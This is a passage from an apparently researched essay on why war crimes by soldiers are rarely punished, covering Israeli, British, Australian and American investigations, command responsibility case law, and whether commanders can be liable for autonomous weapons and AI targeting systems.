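Israel has a more elaborate system for reviewing allegations, and human rights groups have published more figures about it. The Military Advocate General, the armed forces' chief legal officer, decides whether to open a criminal investigation and whether to prosecute. Allegations reach that decision by two routes. If the alleged act could have no lawful military purpose, such as looting a home or beating a prisoner, the case can go straight to the military police. A death in custody automatically leads to a criminal investigation.

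When an attack kills civilians, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) usually conducts a factual review first. The IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024) gives the reason that such deaths are tragic, but most do not by themselves suggest a crime, because they can result from lawful operations. The General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, created in 2014, carries out these reviews. Its members are officers and civilian experts from outside the chain of command for the operations they examine.

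Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group, tracked these reviews for nearly a decade before October 2023. *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*, written by a Yesh Din staff member for +972 Magazine, gives the results. The military referred 664 incidents in Gaza for review, which led to 41 criminal investigations (6%) and one conviction. The person convicted was a tank commander who had authorised the shooting of a farmer in 2021. His sentence was 30 days of military work, similar to community service. According to Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*, the military closed 542 of the 664 incidents without a criminal investigation.

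Other published figures seem to conflict with these because they count different things. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited Yesh Din as saying that 0.17% of military investigations led to a prosecution. That is close to one in 664 (0.15%), so these "investigations" must be mostly preliminary reviews, since one in 41 criminal investigations would be 2.4%. For the 2014 Gaza war alone, the International Commission of Jurists (2022) reported 31 criminal investigations arising from 360 incidents, and the conviction of three soldiers for looting. Yesh Din's total probably leaves out these convictions because looting cases can bypass the factual review.

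### Gaza since October 2023

The military's guidelines allow 30 days for an initial assessment, but the war that began in October 2023 overwhelmed the reviewers. By the end of July 2024, the military had referred at least 1,456 incidents to them. In August 2026 it announced that they had finished about 150, roughly a tenth. Yesh Din knows of only four that led to a criminal investigation.

The military attributes the delay to the scale and intensity of the war, the way Hamas fights, and the difficulty of reaching the places where incidents happened. These are real obstacles, and an unfinished review is not evidence of a crime. But the military itself decided that these incidents needed an explanation, and two years later it still had none for about nine in ten of them. During the delay, soldiers finish their service, witnesses move away and memories fade.

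Battlefield conditions are a weaker explanation for the lack of indictments over deaths in Israel's own detention centres. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The investigation* cites figures from the newspaper *Haaretz* showing that none of 57 criminal investigations into deaths in military custody had led to an indictment. Most of the deaths occurred in facilities with security cameras and potential witnesses. Some of the 57 prisoners may have died of illness, since every death in custody prompts an investigation, but seven had been shot.

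On 19 August 2026 the military announced decisions on five well-known incidents. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) says that two will go to the military police. In the first, in January 2024, troops fired on a car carrying a family in Gaza City. Two girls, one of them five-year-old Hind Rajab, survived at first and telephoned for help. Both girls died, as did the two paramedics who came for them in an ambulance after the army had approved its journey. In the second, in March 2025, troops fired on rescue vehicles at Tel al-Sultan, killing 15 people, including medical workers, and then crushed the vehicles. The military had already removed one deputy commander from the post over that incident.

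Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the other three incidents. In the best known, an Israeli strike in April 2024 killed seven employees of the charity World Central Kitchen. Troops had seen a gunman on one of the charity's trucks, concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy, and tried for about half an hour to reach the charity before firing. The military found "serious failures" in how its troops reached that conclusion, but no reasonable suspicion of a crime, because the commanders had believed they were attacking fighters. Soon after the strike, it had removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three of higher rank. The two other incidents each killed two people from Médecins Sans Frontières, an international medical charity. In one, troops had shelled a building without up-to-date information that it belonged to the charity. Prosecutors told commanders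 to consider action short of a criminal case.

By August 2024, the Israeli military had reported 74 criminal investigations into its troops' conduct in the Gaza war, although *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) described the probes it covered as the first. Forty-four of the 74 concerned deaths in custody and only six concerned illegal use of force. The rest involved mistreated detainees, theft or destroyed property. Killings in combat, which the responsibility-gap argument is mostly about, made up a small part of these investigations.

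Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* counted ten soldiers indicted over the war and two convicted by late summer 2026. One, a reservist, was sentenced to seven months in prison for beating bound and blindfolded detainees. The other stole money in Gaza. According to Yesh Din, his case came to light when he tried to deposit the cash in a bank and it turned out to be counterfeit.

The indictments in these publications add up to ten only if they include five reservists whom the military is no longer prosecuting. Prosecutors had accused the five of torturing a blindfolded prisoner at the Sde Teiman detention centre, in an incident caught on camera. The prisoner had broken ribs and a punctured lung. The arrests of reservists over the incident set off riots. The Military Advocate General at the time, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned after acknowledging that her office had leaked the video, and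 police arrested her a week later. In March 2026, after an intense public backlash, her successor's office withdrew the indictment despite the video evidence.

The military has since given a more favourable account. Its current legal chief, Itai Ofir, said on 3 November 2026 that his office had filed "a fair number of indictments" over Gaza and that more were likely. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF indicted a 'fair number' of soldiers over Gaza conduct* adds that the military has opened 150 criminal investigations and disciplined dozens of soldiers. The military did not immediately say how many people it had indicted, or for what. It has kept most closed cases secret because it worried that international courts would misuse the information.

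The widely quoted statistic in The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* exaggerates how many cases Israel has closed. It comes from Action on Armed Violence, a group that monitors conflicts, which examined 52 incidents that the military had promised to investigate between October 2023 and June 2025. The 88% consists of 46 incidents, but the military had closed only seven of these, without finding fault. The other 39 were unresolved, so the figure is better evidence of delay than of acquittal. Of the six incidents outside the 88%, five ended in internal reprimands and one in prison.

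### Who reviews the lawyers?

Observers disagree about whether the Israeli system is independent enough. A Just Security writer who advised an Israeli commission on the subject considers the basic design sound. Israeli military lawyers answer to other military lawyers, not to the commanders they advise, so they are less tempted to tell a commander what he wants to hear. Prosecutors and operational advisers work in separate departments. In the World Central Kitchen case, the Military Advocate General stepped aside because of an acquaintance with one of the people involved. Complainants can appeal to the civilian Attorney General and the Supreme Court.

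The two departments nevertheless have the same head. Yesh Din objects that the office that approves the use of force also decides whether its consequences were criminal. Ofir supplied evidence for this when he defended the army against a documentary about civilian casualties. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *‘The film distorts reality’* that Ofir rejected the documentary's claims on the ground that his own officers help to validate targets and draft orders. If one of those targets later proves unlawful, a prosecution could embarrass the office that would have to bring it.

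The factual reviews have conflicting purposes, because the military also uses them to learn operational lessons. Israeli law keeps soldiers' statements to the reviewers out of criminal cases to encourage them to speak freely. A Just Security article notes that investigators can still obtain the same information in other ways. A Yesh Din researcher told Drop Site News that the arrangement gives soldiers time to agree on a story. Both points can be true, but the researcher's concern matters more when a review lasts two years. Outside pressure can also cause delays. The Jerusalem Post's *Rollout of IDF alleged Gaza war crimes probe delayed again, source unclear* attributed the late release of the August decisions to apparent pressure from outside the military's legal division, and possibly from outside the military.

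### Britain and Australia

Britain tried to make its investigators more independent of its soldiers. In 2010 the government set up the Iraq Historic Allegations Team to examine claims that British troops had killed and abused Iraqis after the 2003 invasion. A year later the Court of Appeal ruled that the team was not independent enough, because it used members of the Royal Military Police who had been involved with detainees in Iraq. Naval police replaced them. The team received more than 3,000 allegations, many through one lawyer, Phil Shiner, whom a tribunal struck off for dishonesty in 2017. The government closed the team that year. Neither the team nor the smaller unit that took over its remaining cases produced a prosecution.

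Some of the claims were well founded, although Shiner's misconduct gave ministers grounds to say that many were false. In 2006 Corporal Donald Payne pleaded guilty to treating Iraqi prisoners inhumanely. One of them, a hotel receptionist named Baha Mousa, had died in British custody with 93 injuries. Payne went to prison for a year. In 2020 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had killed and tortured detainees in Iraq, but she could not conclude that Britain had deliberately shielded the soldiers from justice.

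Allegations from Afghanistan followed a similar course. The Royal Military Police spent several years investigating hundreds of alleged offences under Operation Northmoor, and closed it in 2019 without a prosecution. The government later set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave, into whether British special forces unlawfully killed people on night raids between 2010 and 2013 and whether the military police investigated properly. It can compel witnesses and establish facts but, like other British public inquiries, cannot find anyone guilty.

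Australia has gone further towards trials. In 2020 an inquiry under Paul Brereton, a judge and army reservist, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It found that none of the killings took place in the heat of battle. Soldiers had planted weapons or radios beside some of the dead to make the killings look lawful in the official record. The deception worked for years because officers who had not been there relied on the patrols' own reports.

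Brereton could compel soldiers to answer questions, but prosecutors could not then use those answers against them. The government therefore created the Office of the Special Investigator, which had to collect evidence from the beginning. In 2023 police charged a former special forces soldier, Oliver Schulz, with murdering an Afghan man in 2012, and he pleaded not guilty. A year later, before any soldier had stood trial for the killings, a court imprisoned David McBride, a former military lawyer, for leaking classified documents about the war to journalists.

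The best-known defendant is Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier. He sued newspapers that had accused him of murder, and in 2023 the judge in that civil case found the central accusations substantially true, on the balance of probabilities. Police arrested him in April 2026. He is charged with murdering five unarmed detainees or ordering their murder between 2009 and 2012, which he denies, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026). The New Daily's *Ben Roberts-Smith's business empire takes a spirited turn* (2026) reports that he was still on bail awaiting trial in mid-November. A criminal court will require proof beyond reasonable doubt, for events that were already 14 to 17 years old in 2026.

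### Where cases drop out

In the table below, the American figures come from *In the Dark*. The Israeli figures come mainly from Yesh Din and, for the current war, also from the military and Just Security. The columns count different things, so they do not show which country punishes more offenders. The right-hand column also mixes incidents that went through a factual review with those that went straight to the police.

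| Stage | US: Iraq and Afghanistan | Israel: Gaza before October 2023 | Israel: Gaza since October 2023 | Why cases drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and record | 781 investigated cases found; total allegations unknown | 664 incidents referred for review | At least 1,456 incidents referred by July 2024 | Units report on themselves; officers disbelieve complainants; records go missing |
| Preliminary review | At least 65% of cases dismissed, at this stage or after fuller investigation | 542 incidents closed without a criminal investigation | About 150 reviews finished by August 2026 | Reviewers accept that the attack was lawful or a mistake; backlogs grow |
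| Criminal investigation | 151 cases judged criminal | 41 investigations | 150 investigations, of which only 4 are known to have followed a factual review | Investigators arrive late, without bodies, access to the scene or willing witnesses |
| Charge | No complete figure | 1 case | 10 soldiers by late summer 2026, apparently including 5 whose indictment was withdrawn | Intent is hard to prove; prosecutors trade immunity for testimony; commanders choose discipline instead; the public objects |
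| Conviction | 130 of 572 alleged perpetrators | 1 soldier | 2 soldiers | Years of delay weaken the evidence; judges find errors in procedure |
| Sentence | Fewer than 1 in 5 alleged perpetrators confined; median 8 months | 30 days of military work | 7 months in prison for the detainee abuse | Plea deals reduce the charge and rule out prison |

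## Command responsibility: when officers answer for their troops' crimes

The Marine Corps charged four officers over Haditha but convicted none of them, and nobody alleged that they had ordered the killings. Under command responsibility, a court can convict superiors of their troops' crimes even if they gave no such order. *Superior (or Command) Responsibility* explains that this liability rests on what the superior failed to do, which is unusual in criminal law.

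The doctrine is appealing as a deterrent because one officer who fears prosecution may restrain hundreds of soldiers. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) also describes it as a fallback for prosecutors who cannot prove that a leader took part in a crime or ordered it. But it makes the officer's guilt depend on facts about other people that are often hard to prove, such as whether the troops obeyed orders and what they told headquarters.

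### What a prosecutor must prove

A conviction requires four things:

1. Control: the accused was the offenders' superior and had effective control over them, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
2. Knowledge: the superior knew of the crimes, or failed to know in a way that the law treats as culpable.
3. Failure: the superior did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the offenders.
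4. An underlying crime: the subordinates committed a crime or were about to commit one.

Many summaries of command responsibility leave out the requirement of an underlying crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), for example, lists only control, knowledge and failure. The omission seldom matters with human troops, because a case normally begins with a crime such as a massacre or torture, but it matters a great deal with machines.

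Effective control depends on the power superiors have in practice, whatever their rank. The Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international criminal law, quotes judges who applied this test to civilians and paramilitary leaders as well as officers. Those judges held that influence alone was not enough. Judges consider, for instance, whether troops followed the accused's orders and whether the accused could discipline them or withdraw them from the fighting. A superior who cannot punish a crime can satisfy the law by reporting it to someone who can.

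Courts differ most over what knowledge they require to hold a commander responsible. The table compares the statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in 1993, with Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Law | Superior | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
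| ICTY statute, Article 7(3) | Military or civilian | Knew or "had reason to know" |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military | Knew or "should have known" in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Civilian | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

Suppose people in an occupied town are talking about killings by soldiers, but no report reaches the general in charge. The ICTY would probably acquit the general, because its judges required a superior to have some information that called for further inquiry. An ICC prosecutor could argue that a diligent general would have found out. If the troops answered to a civilian minister, the prosecutor would need to show that the minister chose to ignore clear information. Article 28 also requires the crimes to result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and ICC judges have disagreed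 about how close that connection must be.

### From Yamashita to My Lai

In early 1945, as American forces retook the Philippines, Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in Manila and elsewhere. Their commander, General Tomoyuki Yamashita, was in the mountains to the north and had lost contact with many of his units. A US military commission sentenced him to death without finding that he had ordered the killings. It held that a commander could be criminally liable if atrocities were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them.

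In February 1946, the US Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene. The majority agreed that commanders have a legal duty to control their troops, but did not review the evidence against Yamashita. Justice Frank Murphy objected that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and had then condemned him for losing control. The Army hanged Yamashita later that month. His case established the duty, but left unclear whether a commander had to know about his troops' crimes to be held responsible for them.

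The Army applied a much more lenient test of command responsibility to one of its own officers after the My Lai massacre of March 1968. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon there, was tried for his own acts rather than under command responsibility, because he had shot villagers and ordered his men to shoot others. A court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life. His sentence was reduced several times, and he spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

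The main test of the doctrine was the trial of Captain Ernest Medina, Calley's company commander. Medina had stayed outside the village for much of the morning and said he learned of the killings too late to stop them. The judge told the jury of officers that they could convict him only if he had actually known that his men were killing civilians, although the Army's field manual also covered commanders who should have known. The jury acquitted him after about an hour. A separate court-martial acquitted the brigade commander of covering up the massacre. The Army dropped its charges against the divisional commander, Major General Samuel Koster, and demoted him by one rank. It charged about two dozen men over My Lai and the cover-up but convicted only Calley.

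### The Yugoslav tribunal

In 1998 the ICTY gave the first detailed international judgment on command responsibility since the trials after the Second World War. The case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards had killed, tortured and raped Serb prisoners. Zdravko Mucić had no written appointment as the camp's commander, but the judges found that he ran it in practice and convicted him as a superior, as well as for some of his own acts. His final sentence was nine years. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because they were not satisfied that his influence over the camp amounted to command. In 2005 the tribunal also acquitted Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian commander charged over the murder of 62 Croats, because prosecutors had not proved that he had control over the killers.

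In 2005 the ICTY convicted Pavle Strugar, a general whose troops shelled Dubrovnik, solely for his subordinates' crimes, although prosecutors had also accused him of ordering the attack. In 2006 it convicted Enver Hadžihasanović, who had led the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps, and Amir Kubura, who had led one of its brigades, on the same basis. Prosecutors never alleged that either man had planned or ordered any crimes. IWPR's *Command Responsibility Convictions* called the two men the first people the ICTY had convicted solely for their subordinates' crimes, but Strugar's conviction came earlier.

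The appeal judges overturned much of the case against Hadžihasanović in 2008, for reasons that varied by location. One issue was whether he controlled the El Mujahedin, a detachment of Islamic fighters, many of them foreign, who had abducted five civilians and beheaded one. ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for the Case of Hadžihasanović and Kubura* (2008) explains that the detachment fought alongside the 3rd Corps but reserved the right to decide which battles to join. To free the hostages, the corps would have had to attack the detachment as if it were an enemy. The judges concluded that the two forces had cooperated without one controlling the other, and they refused to infer that Hadžihasanović was in control merely because nobody else was.

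Soldiers murdered one prisoner and abused six others at a furniture showroom in the town of Bugojno. A military disciplinary body punished them with at most 60 days' detention. The appeal judges agreed that this was too little for murder, but there was also evidence that a brigade might have reported the crimes to a civilian prosecutor. Such a report and the detention together would have met the commander's duty to punish, so the judges overturned his conviction. They also overturned his conviction over later abuse in other Bugojno prisons, because the trial judges had relied mainly on his supposed failure to punish the first crimes as proof that he had reason to expect more.

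One set of convictions stood, concerning a music school in Zenica where soldiers had beaten prisoners and tried to hide it. People outside their brigade had alerted Hadžihasanović, but he made no genuine effort to investigate. JURIST's *ICTY appeals judgment in Hadzihasanovic & Kubura case striking* (2008) gives his final sentence as three and a half years and Kubura's as two.

Kubura's appeal limited what prosecutors can infer from past crimes. His troops looted villages around Ovnak in June 1993, and he did not punish them. Five months later they looted the town of Vareš, 40 kilometres away. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, a digest by the tribunal's successor body, includes the trial judges' reasoning that a superior who leaves known crimes unpunished has reason to know of a real risk that they will happen again. The appeal judges accepted that Kubura's troops probably took his inaction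 as acceptance of looting, but held that his inaction did not automatically prove he had reason to expect the looting of Vareš.

Naser Orić won his appeal in the same year. He commanded Bosnian Muslim forces at Srebrenica, where Serb prisoners were beaten, some of them to death, in 1992 and 1993. The trial judges sentenced him to two years for failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment. But according to ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008), they had identified only one culpable subordinate, the head of the military police, who had not physically committed the crimes. They never determined what crime this man was guilty of, or whether Orić knew or had reason to know about his conduct. They asked only whether Orić knew about the abuse. The appeal judges had no doubt that "grave crimes" had taken place, but they acquitted Orić because these two findings were missing. Prosecutors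 could not point to evidence that would support either one.

### Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a militia called the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion, and some of the troops murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016 the ICC convicted Bemba as a military commander. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* records that he was sentenced to 18 years in prison, and that the appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two.

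The ICC (2018) announced that the trial judges had made serious errors on two issues. First, they had convicted Bemba of some acts that were outside the charges. Without those acts, the case covered one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage. The second issue was whether Bemba had taken all necessary and reasonable measures, and the errors on this issue led to his acquittal on the remaining crimes.

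Bemba had taken some steps. An early inquiry led to the trial of seven soldiers for minor pillage. He visited the country, addressed his troops, wrote to a UN representative and a human rights group, and sent two further missions to look into the allegations. The trial judges found these steps inadequate and thought Bemba mainly wanted to protect his militia's reputation. The first inquiry had not pursued reports of rape, for instance, and armed militiamen had walked among the people one mission interviewed. The judges said he could also have trained his troops properly, kept them away from civilians, dismissed officers and withdrawn sooner.

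On appeal, the ICC (2018) held by majority that such a list was not enough. A court must identify specific measures that were available at the time and a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. Commanders may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each measure, and may choose the one that least disrupts their operations if they can reasonably expect it to work. A wish to protect the militia's image did not make an inquiry inadequate. Bemba could be blamed for an inquiry's shortcomings only if they were serious, he knew about them, and he had the authority and practical ability to correct them. The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a "remote commander" faces with troops in a foreign country.

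Some of this reasoning seems sound. Accused people cannot easily defend themselves against a list of measures they could have taken, and judges have the benefit of hindsight. But many senior commanders are far from their troops, and an inquiry that looks genuine from headquarters is easy to set up. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* also criticises how the majority explained the errors it found. Sadat (2019) wrote in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* that the judges' separate opinions had created considerable confusion about the law.

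### How often the doctrine convicts

The ICTY indicted 161 people. Strugar, Hadžihasanović and Kubura appear to be the only three whose final convictions rest on command responsibility alone. A fourth man, the Bosnian army commander Rasim Delić, died before the tribunal decided his appeal. Judges have also used the doctrine to supplement other grounds of liability. The ICTY's *In Numbers* reports that by September 2016 the tribunal had convicted 32 people for their own part in crimes of sexual violence, four of whom it also convicted as superiors.

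The UN tribunal for Rwanda had more success against senior figures. In 2011, its appeal judges rejected a finding that Théoneste Bagosora, a top official in the defence ministry, had ordered killings during the 1994 genocide. They still held him responsible as a superior, but reduced his sentence from life to 35 years. No ICC conviction under Article 28 has yet survived appeal.

These numbers are small partly because prosecutors who can prove that a general ordered a massacre have little reason to rely on the lesser accusation that the general failed to stop it. The doctrine's record is therefore weakest in cases where nobody can prove an order, which are the cases that need it most.

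### American and Australian commanders

American law is harsher towards enemy commanders than towards American ones. Congress allowed the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay, which try foreign suspects, to convict superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes. The code that governs American troops has no equivalent provision, so prosecutors must either prove that an officer took part in the crime or bring a lesser charge, such as dereliction of duty. After soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, only one officer faced a court-martial, which acquitted him of failing to supervise the soldiers. The Army demoted the general whose brigade ran the prison.

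American juries have also applied the doctrine in civil suits against foreign commanders. In 2000, a jury found two former Salvadoran generals not liable for the murder of four American churchwomen by national guardsmen, after the judge instructed that the families had to prove the generals had effective control over the guardsmen. Two years later, a different jury ordered the same generals to pay $54.6 million to three survivors of torture.

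Germany has separate, lesser offences for superiors who fail to supervise their subordinates or to report their crimes. The maximum sentence for negligent supervision is three years. These offences avoid a common objection to the international doctrine, that a careless officer can be convicted of murder. But a superior commits neither offence unless a subordinate commits a crime.

Australia's Brereton inquiry into killings by special forces in Afghanistan found no evidence that officers above the patrols knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them. That nearly ruled out prosecuting those officers, because Australian law uses recklessness where the ICC's test is "should have known". Under the ICC's test, a prosecutor could still have asked why officers accepted so many similar reports of weapons beside dead Afghans.

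Brereton instead held the officers morally responsible for what happened under their command. In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, stripped medals from a small number of them, reportedly fewer than ten. Jacqui Lambie, a senator and former soldier, had already asked the ICC to investigate senior commanders, arguing that Australia was leaving lower ranks to take the blame. Oliver Schulz and Ben Roberts-Smith, the former soldiers facing murder charges, were not officers.

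### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility may seem to solve the responsibility gap, because a commander can already be guilty of killings that other people chose to carry out. In 2020, the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued that a commander could also be guilty of killings by an autonomous weapon. In their view, a commander's ability to direct such a weapon, confine it to an area or withdraw it resembles an officer's control over soldiers.

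Spadaro replies that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, yet nobody regards a missile as a subordinate. The legal relationship is between people. An officer can train soldiers because they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment if training fails. A machine cannot be disciplined or handed over to a prosecutor, so its commander could never fulfil the duty to punish. Effective control means the ability to perform a superior's duties, so Spadaro concludes that a commander cannot have it over a weapon. Most scholars who have examined the question agree that a weapon is not a subordinate.

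The requirement of an underlying crime is an even greater obstacle, because a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the weapon to a soldier who has an excuse, such as mental illness. Such a soldier escapes punishment, but the officer who let the killing happen may not. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptions for people who could normally be guilty, and a machine never could be.

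The same problem arises with the weapon's human operator. If the weapon behaves so unpredictably that the operator commits no crime, the operator's superior has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Command responsibility therefore tends to fail in the same cases that produce a responsibility gap.

Command responsibility can still apply once a weapon's fault is known. After a weapon has attacked civilians unexpectedly, its operator and commander are both on notice. If the operator uses it again with the required state of mind and commits a war crime, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent that crime, but this would not allow anyone to be punished for the first attack. Spadaro suggests measures a commander could take, such as training operators to recognise malfunctions, limiting where and for how long the weapon operates, demanding reports after attacks, and standing the system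 down until engineers have fixed it.

### Digital subordinates

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, decision-support systems that Israel used to propose targets in Gaza. Commanders would have to "train" such a system by making sure it was properly designed and tested. They would also have to monitor it and intervene when it went wrong. The duty to discipline would apply to the humans behind the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, because their choices shape which targets the system recommends. They think judges could do all this without a new treaty, which governments are unlikely to agree on.

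The proposal rightly looks beyond the last person to approve a strike. According to press accounts that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Israeli analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly checking that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Punishing only the analysts would spare whoever set up that procedure.

Control over a targeting system might be easier to prove than control over the El Mujahedin, because a commander can usually switch the system off without a battle. But the case against its developers would probably fail, because influence over Čelebići did not make Delalić its commander. An engineer may likewise influence thousands of recommendations and still have no power to stop a strike once the army has the software.

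In some respects, what a commander knew could become easier to prove. If the system keeps good records, prosecutors can see which warnings the commander received. Identical copies of a program are also likely to share the same fault, so a past error is better evidence of future ones than the looting at Ovnak was. But Scharf and Bazzy concede that it is difficult to say what a commander should have known about a system whose reasoning is opaque. Orić's case adds another difficulty, because a commander who knows that a system makes mistakes does not necessarily know that a subordinate is committing a crime.

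A commander accused of failing to take the necessary measures could use Bemba's defence. If a general ordered an audit of a targeting system and the auditors missed a serious fault, the majority's reasoning would require prosecutors to prove that the general knew the audit was inadequate and could have corrected it. They would also have to identify a specific step that a diligent general would have taken. Published testing standards would help prosecutors point to a test that the general skipped.

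The most serious obstacle would still be the need for an underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI cannot form intent, but do not explain how its recommendation can then be a crime for which a superior must answer. Judges would have to abandon the requirement that freed Orić, and would then be convicting people of war crimes that nobody had committed with a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and would still require the commander to have been negligent. But Spadaro warns that extending the doctrine this far would make anyone nominally in control of a weapon liable as a superior, and would widen the existing gap between what superiors did and the crimes they are convicted of.

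Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating people who knowingly rely on risky systems as accessories to "digital co-perpetrators". They base this on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for helping a group that attacked the village of Bogoro. But the attackers were people who intended to kill, and Katanga knew it. The Rome Statute requires an accessory of this kind to contribute intentionally, and either to aim to further the group's criminal activity or to know that the group intends to commit the crime. A programmer who merely should have known that a system was dangerous would not meet that test.

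With decision-support systems, prosecutors may not need to treat the AI as a subordinate, because the human analysts who approve the targets are already the commander's subordinates. If analysts approved strikes on people they knew to be civilians, their commander could be liable under the existing doctrine. Liability is harder to establish if an analyst honestly believed the system's output was correct, since an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime.

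## Civilians killed by mistake, and why almost nobody is punished

Israeli prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the World Central Kitchen strike because the commanders had believed they were attacking fighters. The prosecutors were applying an ordinary rule of criminal law that protects most soldiers who kill civilians by mistake.

### What the law forgives

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the state of mind that the crime requires. Suppose an officer orders the bombing of a house that he takes for an enemy command post, and a family of six dies. A charge of intentionally attacking civilians fails because he meant to hit a command post. The other likely charge, launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians, also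 fails because he expected to harm none.

The mistake does not have to be reasonable. If the officer misread the map through gross negligence, he is as innocent of these crimes as if he had checked it carefully. Judges may not believe that anyone could sincerely make so crude an error, but his carelessness then matters only as evidence that he is lying.

American judges at Nuremberg took a similar view of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he feared a Soviet advance that never came. They conceded that the destruction looked unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because he had judged honestly on what he knew. They convicted him on others. The reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes. Soldiers often have minutes to decide and poor information, and few people would accept a command if every wrong guess could put them in prison.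 Heller builds on the same rule in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* to argue that soldiers and machines differ little in criminal responsibility.

The laws of war require more care than criminal law enforces. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and if they are unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must presume that he is. But the Rome Statute does not list failure to verify as a war crime. If officers skip the checks, their state has broken the law and may owe compensation, but the officers have not necessarily committed an international crime.

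Recklessness might close part of this gap. Suppose someone had told the officer that a family might have moved into the house, and he bombed it without checking. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". According to the Red Cross commentary, that includes attacks by someone who accepts that a result is possible without being certain of it, but not by someone who is merely negligent. Judges at the Yugoslav tribunal adopted this reading in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Judges at the ICC have generally read their own statute more narrowly, to require intent and knowledge, so they could acquit an officer whom the Yugoslav tribunal would have convicted.

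The United States has joined neither the protocol nor the court, but its military code includes negligent homicide, manslaughter through culpable negligence, and dereliction of duty. Prosecutors have occasionally used these offences for errors in combat. In 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers on a night exercise in Afghanistan because he thought they were firing at him, and killed four. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter but settled for a finding of dereliction, a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700. The victims' government was an ally and wanted an explanation. Afghan and Iraqi families have rarely had anyone so powerful to press their case. The same offences were available to prosecutors in the strikes described below.

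### How many deaths are mistakes

The legal scholar Gregory McNeal reported that when pre-planned American strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan harmed civilians, about 70% of cases resulted from misidentifying the target and another 22% from weapons malfunctioning. Only 8% followed from a deliberate judgment that the target was worth the expected civilian harm, the kind of decision lawyers and philosophers argue about most. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the research organisation CNA, attributed about half of the civilian harm in American operations to misidentification.

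Both figures describe one technically advanced military, largely in air campaigns against insurgents, and both depend on what that military recorded about its own errors. They would be useless as a guide to Russian shelling of Ukrainian cities or to massacres by militias. They also depend on what counts as misidentification. If a crew correctly identifies an Islamic State building but fails to notice the family living upstairs, one analyst may call it misidentification and another may not. The journalist Azmat Khan visited the sites of American strikes in Iraq and Syria and found misidentification in only 17% of incidents, although these accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. In many others, the military had failed to detect that civilians were there.

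The disagreement matters less for punishment than it seems to, because the mistake rule protects the crew either way. They did not know they were about to kill civilians in either situation.

### Errors that keep recurring

Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State, partly by suing for them. None contained a finding of wrongdoing or recorded any disciplinary action. In *“Mistakes” In War* (2024), the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway and Khan conclude that the people responsible for such mistakes often escape accountability, despite significant evidence that some of the mistakes are criminally culpable. They also argue that states, as well as individuals, have a legal responsibility to prevent certain mistakes.

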